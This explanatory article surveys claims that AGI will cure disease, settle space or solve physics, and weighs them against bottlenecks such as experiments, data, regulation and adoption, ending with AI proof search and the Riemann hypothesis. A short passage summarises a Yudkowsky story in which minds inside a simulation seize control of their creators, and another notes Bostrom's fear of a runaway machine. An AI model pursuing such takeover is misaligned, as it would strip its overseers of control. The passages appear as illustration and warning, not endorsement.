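# Transformative applications claimed for artificial general intelligence, and how feasible they are

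## What AGI is said to make possible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Since the 1960s, people who expect such a system have argued that it would lead to other technologies, including machines that prove theorems unaided, factories that assemble products molecule by molecule, cures for most diseases, new materials, fusion power, self-replicating industry, human brains running as software, and settlements in space. The early claims came from a statistician, an engineer, an inventor and a philosopher. The recent ones come mostly from founders of companies trying to build AGI, who know the technology well and also have investors to persuade.

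### What the words mean

People disagree about what AGI means. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, thinks of it as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports a variant with a 1901 cut-off and Einstein's 1905 discoveries. A system could take over most office work and still fail either version of the test.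 The claim that AGI will cure cancer may therefore refer to a system that can do most jobs or to one that can make discoveries like Einstein's, and it is much more plausible for the second.

Hassabis does not think any existing system qualifies as AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists the gaps he named in an April interview: today's models do not keep learning from new experience, lose track of details over long tasks, and still make basic logical errors. These systems still provide evidence about the claims made for AGI, but the evidence differs from system to system.

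A specialised system does one kind of task. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. It learned from structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, and it has produced a public database of more than 200 million predicted structures. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, handles many kinds of task, from writing software to planning an experiment. AlphaFold's success is good evidence that computation can solve one hard problem in biology when the data are good, but weak evidence that a machine could run a biology laboratory. Judging that requires looking at how general-purpose models do on long, varied work. A capable general-purpose model might also build better specialised systems than people do.

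### From Good to the AI companies

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he argued that the machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

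In that passage Good claims that the machine will invent whatever remains to be invented, but he names no particular application. The step from "could design a better machine" to an explosion needs two assumptions that he does not argue for there. Each generation must improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, and design must be the slow part of making a better machine, rather than, say, building the factory for its components. Nearly every later claim about AGI depends on some version of the second assumption.

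In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines that would build almost anything, atom by atom. He argued that they would lead to cheap manufacturing, medicine that repairs single cells, and easy access to space. AI would speed up this work, because automated engineers would design the machines far faster than human ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a timetable for the same technologies in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which robots the size of blood cells keep people healthy and people eventually move their minds into software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) mainly as a warning, but he had similar expectations of what AI could do. The machine he feared could master molecular manufacturing and send self-copying probes to other stars.

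Once companies began to build general-purpose models, their leaders made similar claims. In *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay that looks a couple of decades ahead, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2024), begins by promising things that would have seemed like magic to our grandparents. He expects fixing the climate, founding a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics" to become commonplace eventually, given nearly limitless intelligence to produce ideas and abundant energy to carry them out. The technology writer M. G. Siegler, who quoted the passage, noted drily that vague timelines reduce the danger of under-delivering. In June 2025 Altman wrote more generally that faster scientific progress would bring enormous gains in the quality of life, according to the extracts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025).

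Hassabis's motto for the whole programme is "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." He has suggested that AI could shrink a decade of drug discovery to weeks and has spoken of an "end of disease" within about ten years, as Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'* recounts. In mid-2025 he said that AGI would let humanity colonise the galaxy, starting in 2030. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) called this remark extraordinary. His statements of October 2026 are more measured. He wants to apply AGI to physics first, with human scientists working alongside it, and he told his interviewer that curing cancer belongs among "hard things, but not impossible things".

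### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and a biophysicist by training, has worked his claims out in more detail than the other company leaders. His main text is an essay of October 2024. "AGI" strikes Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, as an imprecise term with too much science fiction attached, and he substitutes "powerful AI". The definition matters because his predictions run on a clock of five to ten years, and the clock starts only when a system meets it. He expects something like today's large language models in form, though perhaps with a different architecture, different training or several models working together. It has these properties:

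- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch.
- It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. Through these it can act online, give and take instructions, order materials, direct experiments, and watch or make videos, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
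- It does not only answer questions. It accepts tasks that take hours, days or weeks and carries them out on its own, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design its own.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, and each copy absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The physical world, or the software it works with, may respond more slowly and hold it back.
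- The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups tuned for particular jobs.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is much more demanding than AGI as defined at the start. A single system that matched skilled humans at everything would not start his predicted timeline, because it would fall short of the Nobel standard and might be too expensive to run in millions of copies. The number of copies depends on chips and electricity as much as on the system's intelligence.

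From that starting point, he predicts that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, enough to defeat most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. He expects similar gains in neuroscience and hopes for large ones in economic development and government. He mentions robotics, manufacturing and energy only in passing. He concedes that he didn't use a rigorous method to draw up the medical list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong.

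Amodei has restated the claim several times in 2026, and his wording has changed. His January essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition in full and said that powerful AI might be one to two years away, or considerably further. In August he posted that it would be possible "to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* points out that in the same post he called the line that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* compares the post with Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company says more cautiously that AI could "potentially" cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and others. In a video for investors released on 10 November, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of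 the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade.

In the 2024 essay, the five to ten years started when powerful AI arrived. The shorter versions, in the August post and the November video, leave out that condition and sound as if the period starts on the day he spoke. The dates are almost the same either way. The 2024 essay put the results 7 to 12 years away on an aggressive timeline, or late 2031 to late 2036, and five to ten years from August 2026 gives nearly the same window. But that window now holds only if powerful AI is here or very nearly here. His prediction requires about ten years of scientific progress in each calendar year, and IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he told the health news outlet STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet delivering that.

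### Four questions for a feasibility claim

All these people are making feasibility claims. They say that a technology could be built and used, which is separate from whether anyone should want it. Anyone making such a claim has to answer four questions.

1. Does physical law allow it?
2. Is there a workable design?
3. Can it be built and tested?
4. Can it be produced and used at scale?

Intelligence helps more with some parts of developing a technology than with others. It cannot make a spacecraft travel faster than light. It may help enormously with finding a design, which is mostly thinking. It helps less with building and testing, which involve waiting for physical processes to finish, and with production at scale, which requires factories, money and other people's consent.

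An AI system might design a small molecule to block an enzyme that tumour cells need, and chemists might make the molecule and find that it binds the enzyme tightly in a test tube. That would show that physical law allows such a molecule and that the design works for binding the enzyme. Nobody would yet know whether the design works as a medicine, which also depends on whether the molecule can reach the tumour, survive breakdown in the liver, spare healthy tissue, and help the patient once the enzyme stops working. There would be little reason to discuss large-scale production until the molecule had been tested in people.

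Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Hassabis leads, shows that the example is realistic. The company, which raised $2.1 billion in 2026, uses models to estimate how molecules interact with their targets. It must still show in clinical trials that its drug candidates are safe and effective, as Exame notes. Laboratory work, animal studies, human trials and regulatory review account for much of the 10 to 12 years that a drug takes to develop, according to Free Press Journal's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease*. A headline such as "AI designs cancer drug" can therefore be true before anyone knows whether the drug is safe or works in patients.

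Other applications on the list face different obstacles. Amodei thinks that copying a human mind into software is almost certainly possible in principle, but he doesn't expect it within his five-to-ten-year window because of technical and social obstacles. He predicts that scientists might double the human lifespan within that window, but acknowledges that they might not know they had succeeded, because the people concerned would still have to live that long. Elon Musk promises that AI will give everyone the medical care of an American president. Since that care already exists for one patient, the challenge is almost entirely to provide it to everyone else.

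### "Could do" and "will arrive soon"

Statements about AGI often mix two kinds of prediction. An application claim predicts that, given such a system, people could have a certain technology within a certain time. An arrival claim predicts when the system will exist. Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* took its headline from the arrival claim in Altman's essay rather than its claims about the climate or a space colony. Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025) reports that Amodei made one claim of each kind at Davos in January 2025. He added a guess that doubled lifespans might come as soon as 2030, which would require both claims to come true.

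| Claimant | What the system would make possible | When the system would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ever better machines, and through them all later inventions | More probably than not before 2000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Medical nanorobots, minds in software | Human-level AI by 2029 |
| Altman, 2024 | A repaired climate, a space colony, all of physics | Possibly in "a few thousand days" |
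| Amodei, 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years | As early as 2026, or much later |
| Hassabis, 2025 and 2026 | An end of disease, new physics, settlement of the galaxy | Two to three years from October 2026 |

A prediction about when AGI will arrive can fail even if the prediction about what it will do is right, and vice versa. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that keeps a record of such forecasts, marks Good's as closed and incorrect because the twentieth century ended with no ultraintelligent machine. That counts against his timing, but his argument about what the machine would do remains untested. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis's estimate of the time until AGI fell from five to ten years in December 2025 to two to three in October 2026. The shorter estimate doesn't make the end of disease more feasible, because cells will divide and trials will recruit patients at the same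 pace whichever year AGI arrives.

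## What limits the speed-up that intelligence can bring

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years depends on how much extra intelligence helps when there is already plenty of it. Economists ask the same question about other inputs, and call the gain from adding one more unit the marginal return. An air force without enough planes for its pilots, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots until it buys more planes. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking for each task how much being smarter would help and how soon.

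Amodei rejects two simple answers. Some people expect an intelligence explosion to solve every scientific and engineering problem within days, but someone would still have to build the hardware and run the experiments. Others, including the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, have worried that more intelligence would add very little, because a shortage of data or the slowness of society already limits progress. Amodei disagrees because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

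### Five limiting factors

A limiting factor is whatever holds back progress once intelligence is plentiful. Amodei lists five, and calls the list a guess.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do no better, except by speeding up work on a bigger accelerator.
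- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every week, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only three weeks.
- People impose constraints. The law requires clinical trials, patients keep their habits, and governments do as they choose. Amodei thinks that regulation and misplaced fear have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, both of which work.
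- Physical laws set absolute limits. Erasing one bit of information, for instance, takes a certain minimum of energy.

### How much faster one project can go

An old rule from computing puts numbers on this. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that several processors can share. Amdahl's law applies to any process of which only a part gets faster:

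speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Take a ten-year research project in which people spend 40% of the time thinking and 60% waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, p is 0.4 and s is 100. The four years of thinking shrink to about two weeks, but the project still takes about six years because the experiments take as long as before.

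| Share of the time that AI speeds up (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Even if thinking became instantaneous, a project would speed up tenfold only if thinking had taken up at least 90% of its time. That share is close to 100% in pure mathematics, because a proof needs no laboratory, but it is far lower in drug development.

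The formula treats experimental time as fixed, which is too pessimistic. Amodei notes that AI could design better experiments, so that researchers learn more from the first round and go straight to the key questions in the second. If better planning halved the number of rounds in the ten-year project, the six years of experiments would become three, whereas making the thinking another hundred times faster would save only about two weeks.

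### Running more projects at once

A field can also speed up by running more projects in parallel, which doesn't shorten any one of them. Suppose a field starts one ten-year project every year, and so finishes one every year. AI then shortens each new project to six years and lets the field start ten a year. The first new projects finish after six years, and from then on ten finish every year. The field's output has risen tenfold, although each project is less than twice as fast and still takes six years to produce its result.

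Amodei's tenfold claim for biology is mostly of this kind. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI system could pursue them at the same time. He doesn't predict a greater speed-up because of serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because researchers must repeat and revise experiments a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce by logic alone.

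More intelligence can speed up biology in this way only if the field lacks good ideas. Amodei's evidence is that the same few people often make several of the big discoveries, and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists had known about since the 1980s and took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. The example is weaker than it looks because part of that time was spent finding out what CRISPR was. Researchers noticed the repeating sequences in 1987 but didn't show until 2007 that bacteria use them against viruses. More and better thinking would probably still have shortened the delay.

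Scarcity is a harder problem for the parallel route, though it is not listed separately among the five factors. Each extra copy of an AI system needs chips and electricity. Ten times as many experiments need ten times as many laboratory benches, mice and technicians, unless each experiment uses fewer of them. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes systems that join AI to robotic laboratory equipment. These autonomous laboratories could supply some of the missing capacity, but they have to be built first.

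### Calculating instead of experimenting

Much of this waiting would disappear if a computer could work out what an experiment would show. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter. In principle, the Schrödinger equation describes how the electrons behave in any molecule or crystal, and that behavior determines most of the properties that chemists and engineers care about. But nobody can solve the equation exactly for more than a few electrons.

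Electrons repel one another, so a program can't treat them one at a time. It has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all of them. Suppose it divides space into a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points. One electron then needs 1,000 numbers, two need a million, and every further electron multiplies the total by another 1,000. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, together have 28 electrons. They would need 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

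Physicists therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory, uses only the density of electrons at each point in space. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as many take about 1,000 times as long, which a supercomputer can often manage. But the program must estimate how the electrons affect one another, because nobody has an exact formula that is practical to use.

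The estimate can be badly wrong. Designers of LEDs, solar cells and transistors need to know a material's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The simplest version of density functional theory often gives half the true value or less. A more accurate method, called GW, takes computing time that grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. A calculation that took 100 minutes for 100 electrons would take about two years for 1,000. In a 2006 comparison by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, even a full GW calculation was off by 8% for the band gap of diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. These errors are for perfect crystals. A real block of silicon contains impurities, and even an exact solution of the equation would not give its band gap until somebody had measured what was in it.

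A superhuman system might still find better methods than today's. The exponential growth in computation applies to solving the equation exactly by brute force, and there may be much better approximations that nobody has found. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures and does not solve the equation at all. Quantum computers, if engineers can build large and reliable ones, may handle some of these problems directly. Rough calculations already save many experiments, because researchers can simulate thousands of candidate materials and make only the few that look promising. They still have to run the final experiments.

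AI has greatly reduced the resources needed for such calculations. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, collected 2,507 direct comparisons between AI and older methods of analysis from 268 papers in 27 disciplines. Where AI replaced a simulation or a similar calculation from physical principles, it used fewer resources and gave better results in 41.1% of cases, while in another 44.8% it used fewer resources but gave worse results. Where the papers gave figures, AI reduced resource use by a factor of about 614 on average. One neural network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but the average error rose from 18% to 22%.

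AI beat simulation on both cost and quality in 22.2% of comparisons before 2012 and in 49.5% of those from 2020 to 2024. Compared with ordinary statistics, which is already cheap, AI usually gave better results at higher cost, but in 23.6% of cases it was both worse and more expensive. These figures come from published papers, which may underreport AI methods that failed, and only about half of the comparisons gave numerical costs. They also compare only computational methods with each other. A neural network trained to imitate a simulation may run a thousand times faster, but it generally learns the simulation's mistakes too, so its answers still need to be checked in a laboratory.

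### How much a superior mind could infer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, thinks people greatly underestimate how much one can learn from little data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that turns out to be a message, sent as a series of pictures, from beings outside the simulated universe where humanity lives. Time runs so slowly for these beings that people can think for ages between one picture and the next. People work out the physics of the outside world from a handful of pictures and eventually take control of it before the beings notice. Yudkowsky also makes a claim about real machines, that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

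Taken literally, the claim is less extreme than it sounds, because Yudkowsky doesn't say that the machine would know relativity to be true. It couldn't know that from three frames, because they show how many pixels the apple moved, and many different laws of motion fit those distances. Near the Earth's surface, relativity corrects Newton's gravity by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to record. The machine could list relativity among its hypotheses, but it would need better instruments to choose between them, just as particle physicists now need better instruments to choose between theirs.

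The story is more persuasive about evidence that people already have. No one can read all of the millions of published scientific papers, and a system that could combine their findings might reach many results without new experiments. It could also look up general relativity rather than derive it. It would still struggle to work out what known laws imply for a particular cell or material, because it would again be limited by the amount of calculation required and by missing measurements.

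### Testing whether models can foresee results

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well existing models can predict what researchers will find. It introduces a test called CUSP, which has 17,429 questions across eight disciplines, based on 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Some questions ask whether a stated result will appear by a certain date, and some of these contain an altered version of the real result. Others ask which of four methods will lead to the advance, when it will become public, or how the model would achieve it. The main scores cover only advances that came after each model's training data ended.

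GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models, picked the right method 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49.1% at predicting whether a result would appear at all. None of the six scored above 52.6% on that task, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own approaches, they scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what had worked.

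One advance, made public in December 2025, showed that two compounds strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by then. It also chose the wrong mechanism and predicted the discovery for November 2029.

Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o, a much older model, the same background material on 100 advances in AI. People scored 73.0% on the yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o scored 52.5%. So the answers were at least partly predictable, although some participants may have half-remembered results that were already public.

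These scores probably understate how well the models can predict nature. GPT-5.4 did only about one percentage point better on advances from before its training data ended, which it might have read about, so the yes-or-no questions may partly measure how well a model can distinguish a real finding from a slightly altered one. All six models tended to give dates that were too late, but the test contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, so any forecaster who was uncertain would tend to do the same. Predicting a publication also requires guessing what researchers will choose to work on, and GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model. Even so, the gap between 79.2% and 49.1% fits the objection to the falling apple example. Models had become good at recognising a plausible explanation but were still poor at predicting which results would hold, which is what laboratories run experiments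 to find out.

### Adoption

An invention has little effect until people use it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of AI's economic effects will therefore depend on how quickly people put it to use, as it did with electricity, and that the large effects will take decades. They distinguish between invention of new AI methods, innovation in products that use them, adoption by a person or firm, and diffusion through society. In an example from the law review site Jotwell, a company trains a new language model, someone builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms then have to be persuaded to use the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages would still be slow even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast.

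Their main historical example is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little efficiency from electric power until they rearranged the whole building around production lines. They also had to change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Safety concerns also slow the development and use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. The health software company Epic tried a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess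 in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Safety also limits how fast AI can gain knowledge about people, because drug tests and economic policies are experiments on human beings, and societies won't and shouldn't let AI companies scale those up freely.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest adopters will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. People can start using a general-purpose model in their existing work in a way they can't with a specialised product. AI companies matter most in the paper's forecast because they can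 use AI to improve AI without waiting for anyone else. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce far more capable systems within two to ten years of 2025.

AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that if self-driving cars need decades, they are learning inefficiently, and better AI could fix that. This is a good argument where inefficient learning causes the delay. But teenagers already have about 16 years' experience of the physical world when they start lessons, and more efficient learning doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist yet, as when a drug trial has to follow patients for five years.

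Other critics object to the comparison with electricity. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet, which would make the timetables of those technologies poor guides to AI's. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are more critical of the other side, and mock writers who treat AGI as if it could magically dissolve human institutions.

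The two camps are partly talking about different kinds of technology. A doctor can adopt AI in an afternoon by asking a chatbot for advice, which is good evidence of how fast software can spread. It is weaker evidence of how fast new drugs or fusion plants can spread, because those require approval, money and construction. AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face higher barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence also may not apply elsewhere, because it comes from institutions that had good reasons to be slow. A single permissive country or rich company could demonstrate a new technology long before others adopted it.

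### Finding ways round the limits

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he thinks it will find ways around most of them over time, with physical laws the clearest exception. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the bigger accelerator to get the missing data. AI could also help to improve the clinical trial system or create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. In Amdahl's terms, p would rise as the slow steps disappeared.

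Amodei expects diminishing returns from intelligence. He thinks powerful AI will probably build more powerful AI, but that this will affect science less than people imagine, because the remaining delays will have little to do with intelligence. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but a workaround saves no time until it exists, and creating one is itself slow. An accelerator takes years to build. Before a laboratory test can replace a clinical trial, researchers have to show that it predicts what happens to patients, and for a new kind of treatment the only way to check may be to run the trial.

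## How AI systems find and check mathematical proofs

Pure mathematics is nearly all thinking, and it has a way to test results that other fields lack. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. The check often takes minutes, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and discard those that fail.

People check proofs much more slowly. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson offered a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* recounts that after four years of work, twelve referees would only say they were 99% sure of the proof. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to have a computer check it. Most of that time went into formalisation, which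 means translating a proof into a language that a proof assistant can read. AI systems have recently made formalisation much faster too.

### A small proof in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant that began at Microsoft and now belongs to a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO). Here is a complete theorem in it:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
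```

The first line states the theorem that, given two statements p and q and a proof h that both are true, "q and p" is also true. The second line proves this by using `h.right` to extract the proof of q from h, `h.left` to extract the proof of p, and `And.intro` to combine them into a proof of "q and p".

Lean's kernel, a small program at its centre, checks this. One of its rules is that `And.intro` turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The kernel works out that `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p, so the second line proves "q and p". This matches the first line, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had written `h.left` first, the line would prove "p and q", and Lean would reject it. The kernel does this without any information about what p and q mean.

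Authors write long proofs using shortcuts that make Lean search for these tiny steps. The elaborator, a part of Lean much larger than the kernel, expands the shortcuts into basic steps for the kernel to check. As long as the kernel is sound, it will reject a faulty proof, whether the mistake came from the author, an AI system or the elaborator. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

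### The generate-and-check loop

AI systems that look for proofs mostly repeat the same cycle.

1. Someone states the problem exactly, because a vague question gives the checker nothing to check.
2. A model generates attempts. These may be whole proofs, single steps or general strategies, and most of them are wrong.
3. The system tests them, starting with cheap tests. Someone might guess that n² + n + 41 is always prime, and it is for every n from 0 to 39. But n = 40 gives 41 × 41, so a few seconds of arithmetic saves the effort of trying to prove it.
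4. The failures go back to the model. When a Lean proof breaks, the error message gives the line and what remained to be proved there.
5. The system combines partial results. Once it has proved a smaller result, called a lemma, every later attempt can use it. For large projects, people draw up a "blueprint", which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of all the statements and how they depend on one another. Many people or programs can then work on separate pieces at once.
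6. The system formalises the argument, if it has been working in ordinary mathematical prose.
7. The proof assistant checks the result.

Some systems write proofs in Lean from the start, so Lean can reliably check every attempt. Others work in prose, which is closer to how mathematicians think and to most of the models' training data. Until these systems formalise the argument, they rely on a model to judge whether each step is right, and the model may be wrong.

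### From program search to general-purpose agents

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used this loop to look for programs instead of proofs. A language model wrote short programs, another program ran and scored them, and the best ones went back to the model as examples to improve on. One test was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose in a grid with three positions along each dimension so that no three form a line. In four dimensions, this is the same as finding the most cards from the game Set that one can lay out without a matching trio, which is 20. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found an arrangement of 512 points, while the previous best had 496.

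AlphaEvolve (2025), the successor to FunSearch, improved much longer programs in the same way. It found a method of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. Both systems need a score that rises as a candidate gets better. A larger cap set earns a higher score, but a partial proof of a conjecture has no obvious score. The systems also find good examples without proving that no better one exists.

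AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, wrote proofs in Lean. It learned by trial and error, as AlphaZero had learned chess, but its feedback was whether Lean accepted a proof rather than whether it won a game. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems. A companion system solved a fourth, which gave them a combined score at the silver-medal level. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six. *Nature* published a paper about this performance in November 2025.

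By then general-purpose models had overtaken it. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the same contest by writing proofs in ordinary prose. Developers then ran such models as agents, which work for hours or days, use tools such as Lean, and hand parts of the task to copies of themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The agents finished in eleven days. They wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's and proved them, and the only mathematics people contributed was the one-line statement of the theorem. The work was translation on a huge scale, because the agents already had a human proof to follow.

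That month an unreleased version of Claude also found a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which it had been asked to prove but could not. It recommended that a human number theorist check its work. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the result, and Claude formalised it with another employee. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Three months later Alpöge released a proof.

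### What the Riemann hypothesis states

The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is wrong by only about 38,000. Mathematicians want to know how large that error can become.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error in the count of primes to what is now called the zeta function. Its input is a complex number s, which has two parts and corresponds to a point on a plane. When the first part, called the real part, is greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, and another formula extends it to the rest of the plane. The function equals zero at every negative even number, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and each adds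 a wave to the error. The size of the wave at x grows like x raised to the real part of the zero.

Riemann's hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. If so, every wave grows like the square root of x, which keeps the error as small as possible. A single zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like x^0.6, which is about 16 times the square root of x when x is a trillion.

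Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian showed by computer in 2021 that trillions of these zeros lie where Riemann expected, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes. This does not prove that all of them do, and similar evidence about primes has been misleading before. In every case computed directly, the standard formula gives slightly too many primes. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes give too few, and the first known region where it does so is near 10^316.

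### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note on his website. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he lists a timeline from 6 October to 16 November. The starting point was a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which limits how many solutions an equation can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions.

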